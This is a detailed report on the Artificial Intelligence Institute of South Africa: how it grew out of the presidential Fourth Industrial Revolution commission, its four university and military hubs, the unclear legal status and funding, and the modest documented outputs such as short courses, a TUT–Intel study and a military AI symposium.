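# The AI Institute of South Africa and its hubs

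## Why was the institute created, and what was it asked to do?

The Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA) is a national body for developing and applying artificial intelligence. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies founded it with two public universities, the University of Johannesburg (UJ) and Tshwane University of Technology (TUT). They launched it on 30 November 2022 at UJ's Johannesburg Business School. The institute works through hubs, which are units at universities and a military academy. Most hubs are meant to serve particular economic sectors. The idea for the institute came from a presidential commission whose report the government had published two years earlier.

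### The commission and its report

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the commission in his 2018 State of the Nation Address as the "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission". It soon became the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The "fourth industrial revolution", or 4IR, is a label for the economic changes people expect from AI, robotics and related technologies, after those brought by steam, electricity and the computer.

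The government gazetted the terms of reference on 4 December 2018, in the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services' *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). A concept document in the same gazette explains why the government was concerned. The World Economic Forum had just assessed how ready 100 countries were for the future of production, and it put South Africa in the "nascent" group, meaning that the country had a limited production base and its future was at risk. The document cites South Africa's production structure, the strongest in Africa, as a positive, but identifies the shortage of engineers, scientists and workers with digital skills as the most pressing problem.

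The commission had ten tasks. The largest was to write an integrated national strategy, and most of the others were to advise on subjects such as research, skills, infrastructure and small business. It was also to mobilise resources for the measures it proposed and recommend ways of measuring their impact. The terms of reference later printed in the commission's own report kept the task on measuring impact but reduced the one on resources to advising on strategies for mobilising them.

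Ramaphosa chaired the commission, and his deputy was Tshilidzi Marwala, a professor of AI and vice-chancellor of UJ, which later co-founded the institute. According to the Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020), the members came from academia, business and civil society and began work in May 2019. Marwala and the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, handed Ramaphosa the report on 6 August 2020. Cabinet approved it in September, and Ndabeni-Abrahams announced its release on 6 October, as the government news agency SAnews reported in *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020). The text appeared in the Government Gazette on 23 October 2020.

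The longer of the two gazetted versions of the commission's findings is dated March 2020. Some pages, including AI Expo Africa's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa*, date the findings to 2019, which seems to be a mistake.

The shorter version, the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020), has eight recommendations:

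- invest in human capital, mainly by redesigning education and training
- establish an AI institute
- establish a platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials
- secure public data and make it available for innovation
- offer incentives for future industries and for the use of 4IR technologies
- build 4IR infrastructure
- review and amend policy and legislation
- set up a council in the Presidency to coordinate the strategy

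### What the commission wanted from an AI institute

The commissioners made their whole case for the institute in one paragraph of the gazette. They called AI a "bedrock technology" of the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) and argued that the country therefore needed to be able to research, develop and use it. These capabilities, they wrote, "must be embedded within the state". They expected this to produce new knowledge, and applications in sectors such as health, agriculture, education, energy, manufacturing, tourism and information technology. They said the institute should also train people across various sections of society and ensure positive social impact.

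An article that summarises the commission's work, *Recommendations of the PC4IR Report*, fills in who was to do what. Government was to establish the institute together with the private sector, and three other groups each had a part:

- Businesses were to collaborate with the institute on implementation, beginning with pilots and moving on to full use.
- Labour unions were to drive AI training for their members.
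- Academic institutions were to partner with government in building national AI skills and training.

The long version of the report, gazetted on the same day, describes a rather different body. In it, the commissioners asked for a "creative AI, Big Data Analytics, Blockchain, and Cybersecurity Institute", alongside an African AI Forum. One suggested project was a continental blockchain system that would pay musicians their royalties within 24 hours instead of after years. Both versions include research capability inside the state and training for the public, but only the long one includes the royalties project. The founders seem to have taken their mandate from the short version.

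The commissioners named no owner, legal form or host for the institute in either version. Their only reference to ownership, the phrase about the state, might suggest a government agency. But elsewhere in the short version they wrote of embedding research and development within both the state and "institutions of learning", so a university host would also fit.

The commissioners also gave no cost for the institute and no numeric target, not even a number of people to train, although they set figures for other proposals. In the long version, they wanted the sector training authorities, the public bodies that fund workplace training, to spend 20% of their budgets on 4IR initiatives in the first two years and 50% in the next three, with the whole budget aligned by 2028. They also wanted at least 25 computers in every school. More generally, they conceded that weak public finances limited what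 the state could invest directly, and called this "a creative challenge".

Marwala set out a fuller design in March 2020, five months before the report reached the president. In *South Africa must have a stake in artificial intelligence technology*, Marwala (2020) divided AI into the theory and its mathematics, the coding of algorithms, and applications. He argued that the institute should favour applications over theory and pick the parts of the economy where AI could give South Africa an advantage. He wanted a public-private body because the private sector had more capacity. Its board would include AI experts, people from both sectors and representatives of society, and visiting experts would come from places such as Silicon Valley, Zhongguancun in Beijing and Cambridge. The institute would also work with existing African groups, including the Deep Learning Indaba, a network that builds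 AI expertise and was then active in 33 African countries.

This is the most concrete plan for the institute that any commission member published before the launch, but it was a newspaper article. The gazetted recommendation did not include the board or the visiting experts.

### Who would deliver it, and with what money?

Soon after the gazette appeared, Ziyanda Ngcobo, a senior associate at the law firm Webber Wentzel, wrote that the commission had consulted only a limited range of stakeholders and had produced a first draft. It had not explained in enough detail how it would carry out its proposals, who would do the work, what funding they would need or how success would be measured. Ngcobo thought this detail critical for winning public support, avoiding wasteful spending and holding people to account for failures. Ngcobo also wanted the commission to reassure the public that its proposed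 funds and state-owned bodies would be safe from mismanagement, which had been a recurring problem in such bodies.

The criticism was about the whole report, but it applies closely to the AI institute. The commissioners described the long version as "a first draft", with consultations still under way. They did ask for clear accountability within a timeframe that everyone could monitor, and they attached a roadmap, but it mostly leaves the details for later. It starts with a period to review and adopt the recommendations, followed by the coordination council and then "detailed implementation strategies" on themes such as human capital, citizens' data and infrastructure. Ngcobo's last point is hard to answer because the terms of reference had asked for ways of measuring impact.

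Neither the commission nor the department appears to have replied to Ngcobo directly. The nearest thing to an answer is in *Progress made by Department of Communications and Digital Technologies*, where the minister, Ndabeni-Abrahams, said that the department had appointed a 4IR project management office to write a "Strategic Implementation Plan" for the recommendations. Her statement did not cover who would run an AI institute or what it would cost.

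### Two years to the launch

The institute came up again in a budget speech in May 2022, after Khumbudzo Ntshavheni had taken over as minister. In *Communications And Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2022/23*, Ntshavheni (2022) promised to launch an "SA Artificial Intelligence Hub" with academic institutions and industry that financial year, as part of carrying out the commission's recommendations. Its first projects would include some of the apps on DigiTech, a government platform for South African software that she had unveiled the day before. She gave no separate funding figure for the hub.

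A month later, the columnist Johan Steyn (2022) complained in *SA lags several African countries on AI policy* that the government had not implemented any of the commission's recommendations.

Ntshavheni announced the institute's name and founders at a meeting of G20 digital economy ministers in Bali on 1 September 2022. The founders were UJ's business school, TUT and the department. SAnews' *SA to establish Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2022) reported that South Africa meant to use the institute to improve the teaching of robotics and coding in public schools. In remarks carried by TechCentral, Ntshavheni said that pupils at more than a thousand schools were already building robots and would compete in a national robotics challenge the following year.

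This emphasis was new. The commission had treated the school curriculum in coding and robotics as a separate matter, and had wanted the Department of Basic Education to have the resources to introduce it. The paragraph on the institute mentions education only as one of several sectors where AI might be used.

The law firm Michalsons welcomed the news but asked who would run the institute, how the department would fund it, and what strategy it would follow, given that the country had no national AI strategy, policy or regulation. Ngcobo had raised the first two questions in 2020, and they were still unanswered three months before the launch.

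### What the founders said it was for

The institute launched on 30 November 2022, 25 months after the gazette. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (Ai) Institute of South Africa* (2022) described the institute as fulfilling a commission recommendation and aiming to make South Africa a world leader in digital technologies. Marwala told the audience that the founders had created it "in record time", according to the University of Johannesburg's *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute* (2022).

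Ntshavheni and Marwala described the institute's job in overlapping but distinct ways. ITWeb has the fullest report of their speeches. Ntshavheni saw a chance to reskill the labour force, and she wanted the institute to concentrate on "ideation and experimentation" so that its technologies would become commercial products. *SA minister says AI institute should execute ideas* (Sehloho, 2022) records her argument that research had acquired a stigma for never reaching the market. She said universities could no longer teach and produce content "for their own gratification", and that their research should be judged by its impact rather than its quantity. She ultimately wanted a network of hubs across the country, with centres of excellence in the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the regional bloc, and in the rest of the continent.

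Marwala described the institute as a conduit that would carry AI knowledge to industry, society and government, and help spread expertise across Africa. It would also take responsibility for the country's AI capabilities and deal with ethical issues, but it would not replace universities in basic research. He also advocated training for students and for workers whose education had not prepared them for the new technology.

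These two mandates are compatible, since both put application ahead of theory, as Marwala had wanted in 2020, but they would require different measures of success. On Ntshavheni's account, the measure would be the number of products on the market and hubs established. A conduit is harder to assess, because much of its success would show up in other organisations' work.

Cabinet issued the broadest version the next day. In SAnews' *Cabinet welcomes launch of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of SA* (2022), it said the institute "will stimulate economic growth, address unemployment and create a positive social impact". Ntshavheni had used much the same words in her keynote. These aims do little to define the institute's work, because no one could trace a change in national growth or unemployment to a single new institute. Cabinet also again included the expansion of robotics and coding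 in public schools, which ITWeb's account of the speeches omits.

The institute's three founders in November were all public bodies, although the commission had recommended that government create it with the private sector. Marwala had argued for the same thing, and Ntshavheni had promised industry partners in May.

Five days after the launch, the heads of those bodies set out their plans in a newspaper article, *South Africa's new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy* (Mpedi, Maluleke and colleagues, 2022). They gave the institute legal and ethical questions to work on, such as who is to blame when a self-driving car harms someone, and whom the car should spare if it cannot spare everyone. They expected the institute's work on these questions to help in drafting and amending laws.

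### Promises specific enough to check

The department launched the institute within the 2022/23 financial year, as Ntshavheni had promised. Other commitments from that period are specific enough for an outsider to check. All but the last were made on or before launch day, though Cabinet repeated the one on schools the day after the launch.

1. TUT would get its hub in early 2023. (The department's notice had advertised the hubs of both universities for 30 November, but on the day only UJ's opened.)
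2. Four more hubs would follow at four other universities during 2023, as Ntshavheni told the launch audience.
3. The hubs would grow into a national network, with centres of excellence in SADC countries and elsewhere in Africa. Ntshavheni set no date.
4. UJ and TUT would house a set of "catalytic projects": AI for mining, a large government data cloud, AI for the motor industry's infrastructure, modern public services, digital farming and AI-enhanced food production. These also had no dates.
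5. Some of the apps on the DigiTech platform would be among the institute's projects, as Ntshavheni had said in May 2022.
6. The institute would expand the teaching of robotics and coding in public schools.
7. Schools that teach science but have no laboratories would get virtual ones for their experiments. This was the "first product" in the founders' article of 5 December 2022.

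## How are the hubs organised, and who pays for them?

The founders planned a central institute at UJ's Johannesburg Business School and a growing number of hubs that feed into it. Each hub covers certain sectors of the economy and works on some of the government's "catalytic projects", such as AI for the motor industry. At the 2022 launch, Ntshavheni called the UJ and TUT hubs the first phase of many, ITWeb reported.

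She argued that a network would let universities, companies and countries pool their expertise on Africa's long-standing problems instead of competing, and would stop any region from falling behind. She also noted that UJ and TUT have the country's largest student population from historically disadvantaged backgrounds. Nick Bradshaw, the founder of an AI industry association, made a similar argument when the fourth hub opened. He said in AI Expo Africa's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit (DAIRU) opens in South Africa* that knowledge should not be concentrated in just one or two academic institutes, and that regional hubs could each draw on local strengths.

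Four hubs had opened by May 2024:

| Hub | Opened | Host | Sectors or themes | Named head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UJ | 30 November 2022 | Johannesburg Business School | manufacturing, retail, fintech, digital mining, energy, digital banking and identity, criminal justice | none found |
| TUT | 24 March 2023 | TUT, Pretoria | motor industry, farming and food, manufacturing, tourism, health, transport, telecommunications | Anish Kurien (acting) |
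| CUT | 29 February 2024 | Central University of Technology, Bloemfontein | agriculture, manufacturing, natural language processing, tourism | none found |
| DAIRU | 3 May 2024 | South African Military Academy, Saldanha | defence | Moses Khanyile |

### The three university hubs

The UJ hub opened with the institute and is based with it at the business school, so it is hard to tell the two apart. When TUT opened its own hub four months later, the school's dean, Randall Carolissen, speaking for the UJ hub, said that public and private organisations had inundated it with requests to collaborate. The University of Johannesburg's *UJ and TUT collaborate to launch TUT Hub of the AI Institute* (2023) lists four projects the UJ hub was then working on: a virtual marketplace, biometric systems, development of the criminal justice system, and AI in farming and food production. It does not name a director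 for the hub.

The TUT launch was also the first public engagement for Mondli Gungubele, who had just succeeded Ntshavheni as minister. Three different lists of the hub's sectors date from that event, and only health appears in all of them. *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches the Tshwane University of Technology Hub* (2023), the South African Government's official notice, lists manufacturing, healthcare, and farming with food processing. Gungubele's speech listed the motor industry, health, transport, digital identity and mobility. ITWeb published the longer list in the table.

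The division of sectors between TUT and UJ is also loose, and both hubs cover manufacturing. Ntshavheni had assigned digital identity to UJ, but Gungubele assigned it to TUT. UJ had a farming project, although farming was one of TUT's sectors, and TUT had a project with the same name. The other three catalytic projects in the official notice were AI training for public servants, infrastructure for the motor industry, and the modernisation of public services. The overlap between the hubs may do no harm if the universities work together, but a company looking for a partner would struggle to tell from the sector labels which hub to approach.

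Anish Kurien, the TUT hub's acting director, explained its breadth by saying that TUT had worked on AI for quite some time and had brought together many of its research and innovation projects to support the hub (Mzekandaba, 2024, *South Africa scales up number of AI hubs*). The hub therefore seems to have started largely as a collection of existing work. By April 2024 it had also taken up generative AI and large language models for education. But Kurien emphasised skills most, and said that one of the institute's objectives was to expose students and young scholars to AI.

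Kurien, a professor of electrical engineering, was already acting director in July 2023, when MyPressportal's *The South African Artificial Intelligence Industry Association Launches in Pretoria* (2023) quoted him. He still held that title on 19 June 2025, when he was also directing the French South African Institute of Technology at TUT, according to *TUT clinches prestigious AI Research Chair, elevating its global standing in innovation* (Tshisikhawe, 2025). So the hub had an acting head for at least 23 months. It is unclear why TUT did not fill the post permanently in that time, or who has held it since.

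The third hub opened in Bloemfontein on 29 February 2024, at the Hotel School of the Central University of Technology (CUT). Its partners are the department and the Free State provincial government. The university's *CUT’s AI Hub offers new research and innovation opportunities* describes the hub's main purpose as improving agriculture in the country's central region. Alfred Ngowi, the deputy vice-chancellor for research, said the university had chosen the hub's four themes to fit regional and national needs. Three of them, agriculture, manufacturing and tourism, were already on TUT's list. The fourth is natural language processing (getting computers to work with human language), a technique that could serve any sector.

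### The military hub

The fourth hub is the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit (DAIRU), which Gungubele launched with the Department of Defence. He described it as the first of its kind in Africa. Its host, the South African Military Academy, is part of the South African National Defence Force and houses Stellenbosch University's Faculty of Military Science. The link with the university seems close, as the unit's press contact in the official notice, the South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches fourth hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2024), has a Stellenbosch University email address.

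According to the notice, the unit's aim is to use AI to elevate the defence sector and maintain "strategic advantage and national security". AI Expo Africa lists more practical aims. The defence force wanted stronger cyber resilience, better maritime and border security, help against illicit trade and trafficking, and more efficient operations on and off the battlefield. It also needed a continuous supply of skilled AI practitioners for the cyber command and space command section it had already set up. Lieutenant General Michael Ramantswana, the force's chief of staff, said it should develop its own AI as well as use other people's, and called collaboration with industry and universities essential.

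*SA opens Africa's first military-focused AI hub* (Mzekandaba, 2024) reports that Gungubele expected an exponential rise in military AI over the next decade. He said the military was seeking to build AI into weapon systems to make them more precise, and to support human operators with AI-driven robots on the battlefield. It is not clear whether he meant South Africa's forces or armed forces in general. He also described using AI analysis to support complex decisions in long-term defence planning.

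Gungubele and the unit's director, Moses Khanyile, warned about an arms race. Khanyile said that nuclear weapons had kept an uneasy peace between the superpowers for seven decades, and that AI had started a new global race that needed oversight. Gungubele called for clear guidelines and measures to reduce the risk of conflict. Both were talking about global rules, and the reports of the launch do not mention any rules for DAIRU itself, such as a limit on research into autonomous weapons or an outside body to review its projects. This is a significant gap for a unit that wants to contribute to battlefield operations.

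### Plans for more hubs

In 2022 Ntshavheni promised hubs at four more universities during 2023, but none opened that year. CUT's hub opened in February 2024, and the next one went to a military academy.

Kurien said in April 2024 that the plan was still to expand across the country, with more hubs in different sectors. At the DAIRU launch, Gungubele said he wanted hubs to cover water and waste management, the move to cleaner energy, the built environment, health, telecommunications, media and languages. Two of these, health and telecommunications, were already among TUT's sectors. He seems to have wanted hubs that were more specialised than the first ones, but Mzekandaba's report has no hosts or dates for them. Web and news searches for a fifth hub found none.

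Other AI centres have since been launched or planned. The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched a hub on AI safety, peace and security on 28 September 2025 (University of Cape Town, *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates*, 2025). In November 2026, Whitehead reported that preparatory work had begun on a centre to build AI skills with Chinese institutions (*South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre*). It is too early to tell whether AIISA will be involved in that centre.

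UJ opened an AI and the Law Institute on 17 October 2025. UJ's *Prof Mpedi leads Africa's legal revolution* (2025) presents the institute as a way to shape the legal frameworks for AI. The vice-chancellor, Letlhokwa Mpedi, co-wrote the 2022 article that gave AIISA much the same task. It is unclear how the two institutes are supposed to divide this work.

### What kind of body is the institute?

The official statements on the hub openings describe the institute as a joint project of its three founders. The University of Johannesburg called it a partnership, and Bizcommunity called it a "collaboration". The statements do not mention a founding law, a board or chief executive for the institute as a whole, or any staff of its own. The institute is therefore most likely based on agreements between the partners, though none of them seems to have published one.

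By contrast, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Annual Report for the 2024 / 2025 Financial Year* (2025) gives the legal basis of the department's established public bodies, such as the Post Office, the communications regulator and the state IT agency. Even the small, self-funded non-profit that manages the country's .za internet addresses has its legal basis in an act of Parliament.

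AIISA's legal status affects how easily outsiders can scrutinise it. A statutory body normally has public accounts and a board that Parliament can question. If AIISA is only a partnership, the hosts would normally employ its staff, sign its contracts and hold its money, and its spending would be spread across their separate accounts.

It is also unclear who directs the hubs. ITWeb reported that at the TUT launch, the university's vice-chancellor, Tinyiko Maluleke, said TUT and UJ would work "guided by" the department. A year later, CUT said its own digital transformation strategy would guide its hub's operations. Perhaps the department sets the general direction and the hosts decide the rest, but no published document seems to confirm this.

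In the annual report, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, lists the "successful operationalisation" of the institute among the department's achievements for 2024/25. The head of the department counts its "launch and operationalisation" as a highlight of the year. The institute had launched in November 2022, as a performance table in the same report confirms, so the department head may mean DAIRU, the only hub that opened in 2024/25. Neither official explains what had become operational.

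That table covers the department's programme for the information society and digital skills. It lists the founding of the institute as an achievement of 2022/23. For 2024/25, the programme's AI target was to draft a national policy. The programme had no target for the institute or its hubs, so officials could meet its AI target even if the hubs did nothing.

### The missing budget

No figure for the institute's budget has been found. The best evidence is the list of the department's transfer payments (money it passes on to other organisations) in the 2024/25 annual report. The list includes neither the institute nor any of the host universities.

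The department did transfer money to seven public bodies that year, including the National Electronic Media Institute of South Africa (NEMISA), a training institute that received R97.0 million and taught digital literacy to about 60,000 people. The department also paid about R40.8 million in membership fees to seven international organisations. It reported no conditional or earmarked grants and no donor funds.

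The department could still have supported the hubs by paying suppliers directly, for example for equipment or events, because such spending would not appear as a transfer. The most likely source is the programme that covers AI and digital skills. It spent R65.8 million in 2023/24 and R62.5 million in 2024/25, but that covered all its work, including online government services, so the hubs could have received only part of it. Its spending on training and development fell from R7.2 million to R15,000 over the same period, so the department can hardly have paid for much training at the hubs from that line in 2024/25.

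One year's report cannot settle the matter for other years. The UJ and TUT hubs opened in the 2022/23 financial year and CUT's in 2023/24, so any start-up grants for them would probably have been paid before April 2024. DAIRU opened in 2024/25, but its money may come from the defence budget. At its launch, Gungubele said the government's defence policy review came with a significant allocation for AI-related defence technologies. Mzekandaba's report gives no amount and does not mention a share for the new unit. Two web searches for a parliamentary reply or committee briefing on the institute's funding found nothing.

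Most of the hubs' visible resources come from their hosts and outside partners. TUT contributed its existing research projects, and UJ housed its hub at its business school. DAIRU was to draw on government, Stellenbosch University and the private sector, according to AI Expo Africa. The Free State government is a partner in the CUT hub, but the university's announcement does not mention a financial contribution.

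TUT has the most documented outside support. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the chipmaker Intel in 2023, and the two planned to open an AI career centre on 22 May 2024 (Tshisikhawe, 2024). The French Embassy supported a two-day research seminar that the hub organised in March 2025 (Mkize, 2025). Support of this kind pays for particular activities and would not normally cover salaries or a permanent director.

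TUT also won a research chair in applied machine learning and AI in 2025, co-funded by the science department and the National Research Foundation. Karim Djouani leads it under the French South African Institute of Technology, with support from Kurien. The chair is not formally part of the hub, but the two share a senior researcher. The clearest example of national government funding close to a hub therefore comes from the science department, which did not found the institute.

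### How CAIR and the MIND Institute compare

The science ministry has its own network, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), which covers nine universities, including Cape Town, Pretoria, Stellenbosch and Sol Plaatje. Its funding is much easier to find. The science minister, Blade Nzimande, said in reply to a parliamentary question that the government had invested R484 million over four years in AI, blockchain and related technologies. iAfrica reported that the money supports CAIR and a wider platform for research on digital capabilities. The platform was allocated R98.5 million for 2025/26.

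R484 million over four years averages R121 million a year. That is almost twice what the communications department spent in 2024/25 on its whole programme for AI, digital skills and online services. The comparison is rough, because the R484 million also paid for work outside AI and iAfrica does not give CAIR's share. Still, Parliament could get a figure for the science department's spending in this field by asking its minister.

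The two networks also have different purposes. CAIR does research in fields such as machine learning, AI ethics, adaptive systems and speech technology. AIISA's founders wanted it to turn AI into products and skills, and Marwala had said that it would not replace the universities' basic research. In principle, AIISA's hubs could apply the knowledge that CAIR produces. The division is not strict, since CAIR also works on AI for development, and Stellenbosch University belongs to CAIR and also supports DAIRU.

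The Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery (MIND) Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand is an example of what a single university centre can cost. It began in November 2024 with an initial investment of $3.3 million and 34 research fellows, according to *South Africa’s Wits University Launches Pan-African AI Institute*. That was roughly R60 million at the time, about as much as the communications department's AI and digital skills programme spends in a year. In *Wits gets new AI hub to advance research*, MIND's director, Benjamin Rosman, says that most local institutions focus on applications when they talk about AI, whereas MIND focuses on the fundamental science. AIISA's hubs may need less money than MIND if they mostly apply existing methods, but four hubs would still need staff and computing power every year.

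## What have the institute and its hubs produced?

The hubs have mostly produced short courses, events and policy advice. TUT's hub has the fullest record. Its study of AI at African universities is the only substantial publication found under a hub's name. DAIRU, the military hub, has co-hosted an international symposium. There is little public record of work by the UJ and CUT hubs. No prototype, patent, company or commercial product from the four hubs has been found.

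*A Study on the AI Landscape of Universities in Africa* (Kurien and Agbokponto Soglo, 2024) lists five objectives from the framework for establishing the institute: collaboration with the rest of Africa, development of industry and small businesses, research and development, approaches to governance and ethics, and training. The list has no targets or dates.

### Training

The only training with a known number of participants took place at TUT. In October 2024 its hub and the university's student leadership office brought together 15 students, mostly first-years from a leadership programme, for a free course in computer vision (getting computers to recognise objects and people in images). Engineering students joined them, but Tshwane University of Technology's *TUT AI Hub partners with Augmented Startups to offer Top Juniors* (2024) does not give their number. Augmented Startups, a partner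 of the hub, provided the course, which covered Python programming, image detection and a free library of image-processing code. Students were then meant to take a more advanced course with practical applications. It is unclear how many finished the first course or whether the second took place.

TUT announced a longer course later that month, to start in 2025. *TUT launches AI short course for students in 2025* (Mkize, 2024) describes an eight-hour introduction for people with no background in AI, followed by 120 hours on the fundamentals. Intel supports the content and recognises those who complete the course. Kurien said TUT had started with its own students, and the university was preparing an online version for staff and the public. No enrolment or completion figures were found, so most of the course can only be described as announced.

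TUT and Intel also planned to open a career centre in May 2024. According to Kurien and Agbokponto Soglo, it would teach the same Intel course, along with Intel's oneAPI programming tools, as part of an honours programme in electrical engineering. It is not clear whether the centre opened on time. In all three cases, an outside company supplies at least some of the teaching material, and the hub seems mainly to organise the courses and find students.

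CUT has much larger ambitions. Its hub is on the university's list of funded strategic projects for 2026, but not on the 2025 list. According to Central University of Technology's *Strategic Projects*, CUT wants to train more than 10,000 academics, students and staff in AI literacy within one to three years. It has not reported how many people it has trained so far. Its other goals for that period include setting up a governance framework for the hub and buying "critical infrastructure", so the hub still seems to have been at an early stage two years after its launch. Within seven to ten years, CUT also wants a 30% increase in "AI-driven economic outputs", but the target is impossible to check because CUT does not define these outputs or give a baseline.

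DAIRU's director, Moses Khanyile, wrote in a newsletter from AMD (2024), the defence industry's trade association, that the unit would also offer postgraduate programmes and short courses on AI. Enrolment for the 2025 academic year was to begin in the second half of 2024. It is unclear whether any students enrolled.

The only event found under the UJ hub's own name is the Google Africa Internet Academy, a workshop it hosted with UJ's Centre for Data and Digital Communications on 11 and 12 September 2023. The audience included business and technology leaders and entrepreneurs, and the sessions covered technology policy, cloud services, security and the hub itself, according to the University of Johannesburg's *JBS hosts Google Africa Internet Academy*. This was the academy's fifth edition, so the hub had joined an existing series. The university does not give an attendance figure.

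### Applied projects

TUT's hub started largely as a collection of existing work. Projects that TUT was already running at the time are not achievements of the hub, even if the hub later helped them.

TUT's three "catalytic projects", in health, manufacturing and farming, were probably all under way before its hub opened in March 2023. AI Expo Africa listed them at the institute's launch. At the hub's opening, Gungubele, then the minister, described the catalytic projects at TUT and UJ as "already in place", according to the South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches Tshwane University Technology hub*. Neither source gives start dates for the individual projects.

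The work on generative AI and large language models for education is more likely to have begun at the hub. Kurien told Mzekandaba in April 2024, a year after the hub opened, that it was a "new area". But he did not name a school, a partner or a working tool, and no later source has been found that shows what became of the work.

The hub showed some of this work at a seminar in Pretoria on 4 and 5 March 2025, with researchers from South Africa, France, Switzerland and Greece. TUT's researchers presented projects in farming and telecommunications. The vice-chancellor, Tinyiko Maluleke, said the hub had worked on the effect of climate change on food security and on healthcare for people with disabilities or severe injuries. The projects appear to be running, but *TUT convenes top AI researchers from SA and Europe to reflect* (Mkize, 2025) describes them as the university's and gives no results,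 such as the number of farms or patients reached.

UJ's hub had a longer list of nine catalytic projects at the launch. They covered mining, a government cloud, the motor industry, public services, farming, AI training for public servants, a biometric system, development of the criminal justice system and a coal renewal programme. UJ said in March 2023 that it was working on three of the nine, but no later progress report on any of them has turned up. A finished government cloud would normally leave traces such as contracts and an official opening, so UJ's hub probably did not complete that one, though smaller projects could have ended without publicity.

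Central University of Technology's hub has an even thinner record. When the hub opened in 2024, the university announced research themes but no individual projects. Its 2026 plan leaves commercialising AI innovations until years four to six.

### Research

The TUT and Intel study, published in March 2024, is the clearest example of a finished output that belongs to a hub. It examined how ready African universities were to train people to work in AI. Intel initiated the study, and Kurien, as the hub's acting director, wrote it with Bienvenu Agbokponto Soglo, Intel's director of government affairs for Africa.

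They chose 11 countries and looked at a sample of universities in each, using information that was freely available online, mainly on the universities' own websites. They recorded degree programmes, research institutes, national AI policies and partnerships with global companies. Their annex lists 46 degree programmes, which break down by region as follows:

| Region | Countries | Programmes listed | Average per country |
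|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia | 15 | 5.0 |
| Southern Africa | South Africa, Mauritius | 10 | 5.0 |
| East Africa | Kenya, Rwanda | 9 | 4.5 |
| West Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire | 12 | 3.0 |

Kurien and Agbokponto Soglo ranked North Africa highest for the maturity of its structured AI programmes, followed by Southern, East and West Africa. They did not give a scoring method. The programme counts fit this order fairly well, except that North and Southern Africa have the same number. All six Egyptian programmes are undergraduate degrees, while all six South African ones are master's degrees. In West Africa, many entries are general computing degrees, some with a specialisation in AI.

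The South African programmes are at UJ, Cape Town, Stellenbosch, the University of the Witwatersrand (which has two) and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. Neither TUT nor CUT is on the list, although both host hubs. They may still have taught AI, since the list covers only dedicated programmes, but their absence suggests that the department did not choose its hosts mainly for their AI degrees.

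The authors made three main recommendations for universities, which they adapted from an article on generative AI and higher education:

- write new AI curricula around African problems in areas such as health, farming and climate change
- give students experience of applying AI to real problems in the workplace
- offer courses of a few weeks to a few months for people who need to retrain

They also wanted universities, government and industry to work together more closely. The obstacles they named were the cost of computing equipment, unreliable electricity and internet access, and the loss of experts to richer countries.

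They recommended one product by name, Intel's "AI PC", which has a dedicated chip for running AI on the machine instead of in the cloud. They argued that it would make AI training more affordable. They may be right, but Intel initiated the study and employed one of its two authors, as they disclosed, and they did not compare the machine with any competitor's.

A bigger weakness is the data, because a university with a poor website would look as if it taught little AI. The study acknowledges that its picture of West Africa might not reflect what universities there offered. Clear information on Kenya and Nigeria was also hard to find, and for five of the countries the study found nothing on partnerships with global companies. It also does not report how many students enrolled in the programmes or graduated from them. The study is therefore a useful directory of what universities advertised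 in early 2024, but weak evidence of how many people they could train.

One paper proposes seven indicators for identifying the universities likely to lead in AI: degree programmes, the extent of research, research output, training for the community, partnerships, support for start-ups and investment in infrastructure. It does not score any university on them. The indicators would also be sensible measures for the hubs. The paper found no programmes at African universities specifically for helping start-ups use AI, although developing small businesses is one of the institute's objectives.

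In TUT's publicity for the study, *New study by TUT and Intel looks into Africa’s readiness to train*, Mkize (2024) wrote that it had found South Africa "among the least tech-ready" to benefit from AI. That claim does not appear in the study, which ranked Southern Africa second of the four regions for AI programmes and placed it in the leading group with North Africa for research institutes.

Other research is harder to attribute to the hubs. Khanyile said that DAIRU would do academic and applied research for the defence department, and that the faculty would share findings in its own peer-reviewed journal, *Defence Innovation and Management in Africa*. That was a plan in 2024, and no article from the unit has been found. No hub seems to have published a list of papers written under its affiliation, which would be the simplest way to show its research output.

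### Policy work

DAIRU's clearest documented activity is the symposium it co-hosted in Stellenbosch from 11 to 14 November 2024 with the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an initiative of the Dutch government. Guests came from the armed forces, government, industry, universities and civil society. *Shaping Responsible Military AI* (Dalton, 2024) reports that the panels discussed the use of AI in the South African military, the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons, and how well states and companies were complying with international law. Khanyile gave the keynote on governance. The symposium brought DAIRU into an international debate on limits to military AI in the year DAIRU was launched. Dalton does not mention any agreed statement or recommendations, so the event's influence is unknown.

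The three university hubs took part in government talks in Pretoria on 7 August 2025. Gungubele, by then deputy minister, had called the meeting to discuss a National AI Network of Experts, which would write plans for carrying out the national AI policy in each sector. According to Mkize, the participants included Microsoft, Meta, research councils and the association of local governments. Kurien spoke about how universities can help government turn research into policy and services. Elisha Markus, director of CUT's hub, discussed how universities could adapt their curricula and outreach to give young people and underserved communities AI skills. Carol Tetsoane, coordinator of UJ's hub, also attended.

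This was the only activity found that involved all three university hubs. But the meeting was about forming the network, and there is no evidence that the network has since been formed or has written any plans. The policy the network was supposed to implement had not yet gone to Cabinet. Kurien had also contributed to discussions on that policy, though it is not clear which parts he influenced.

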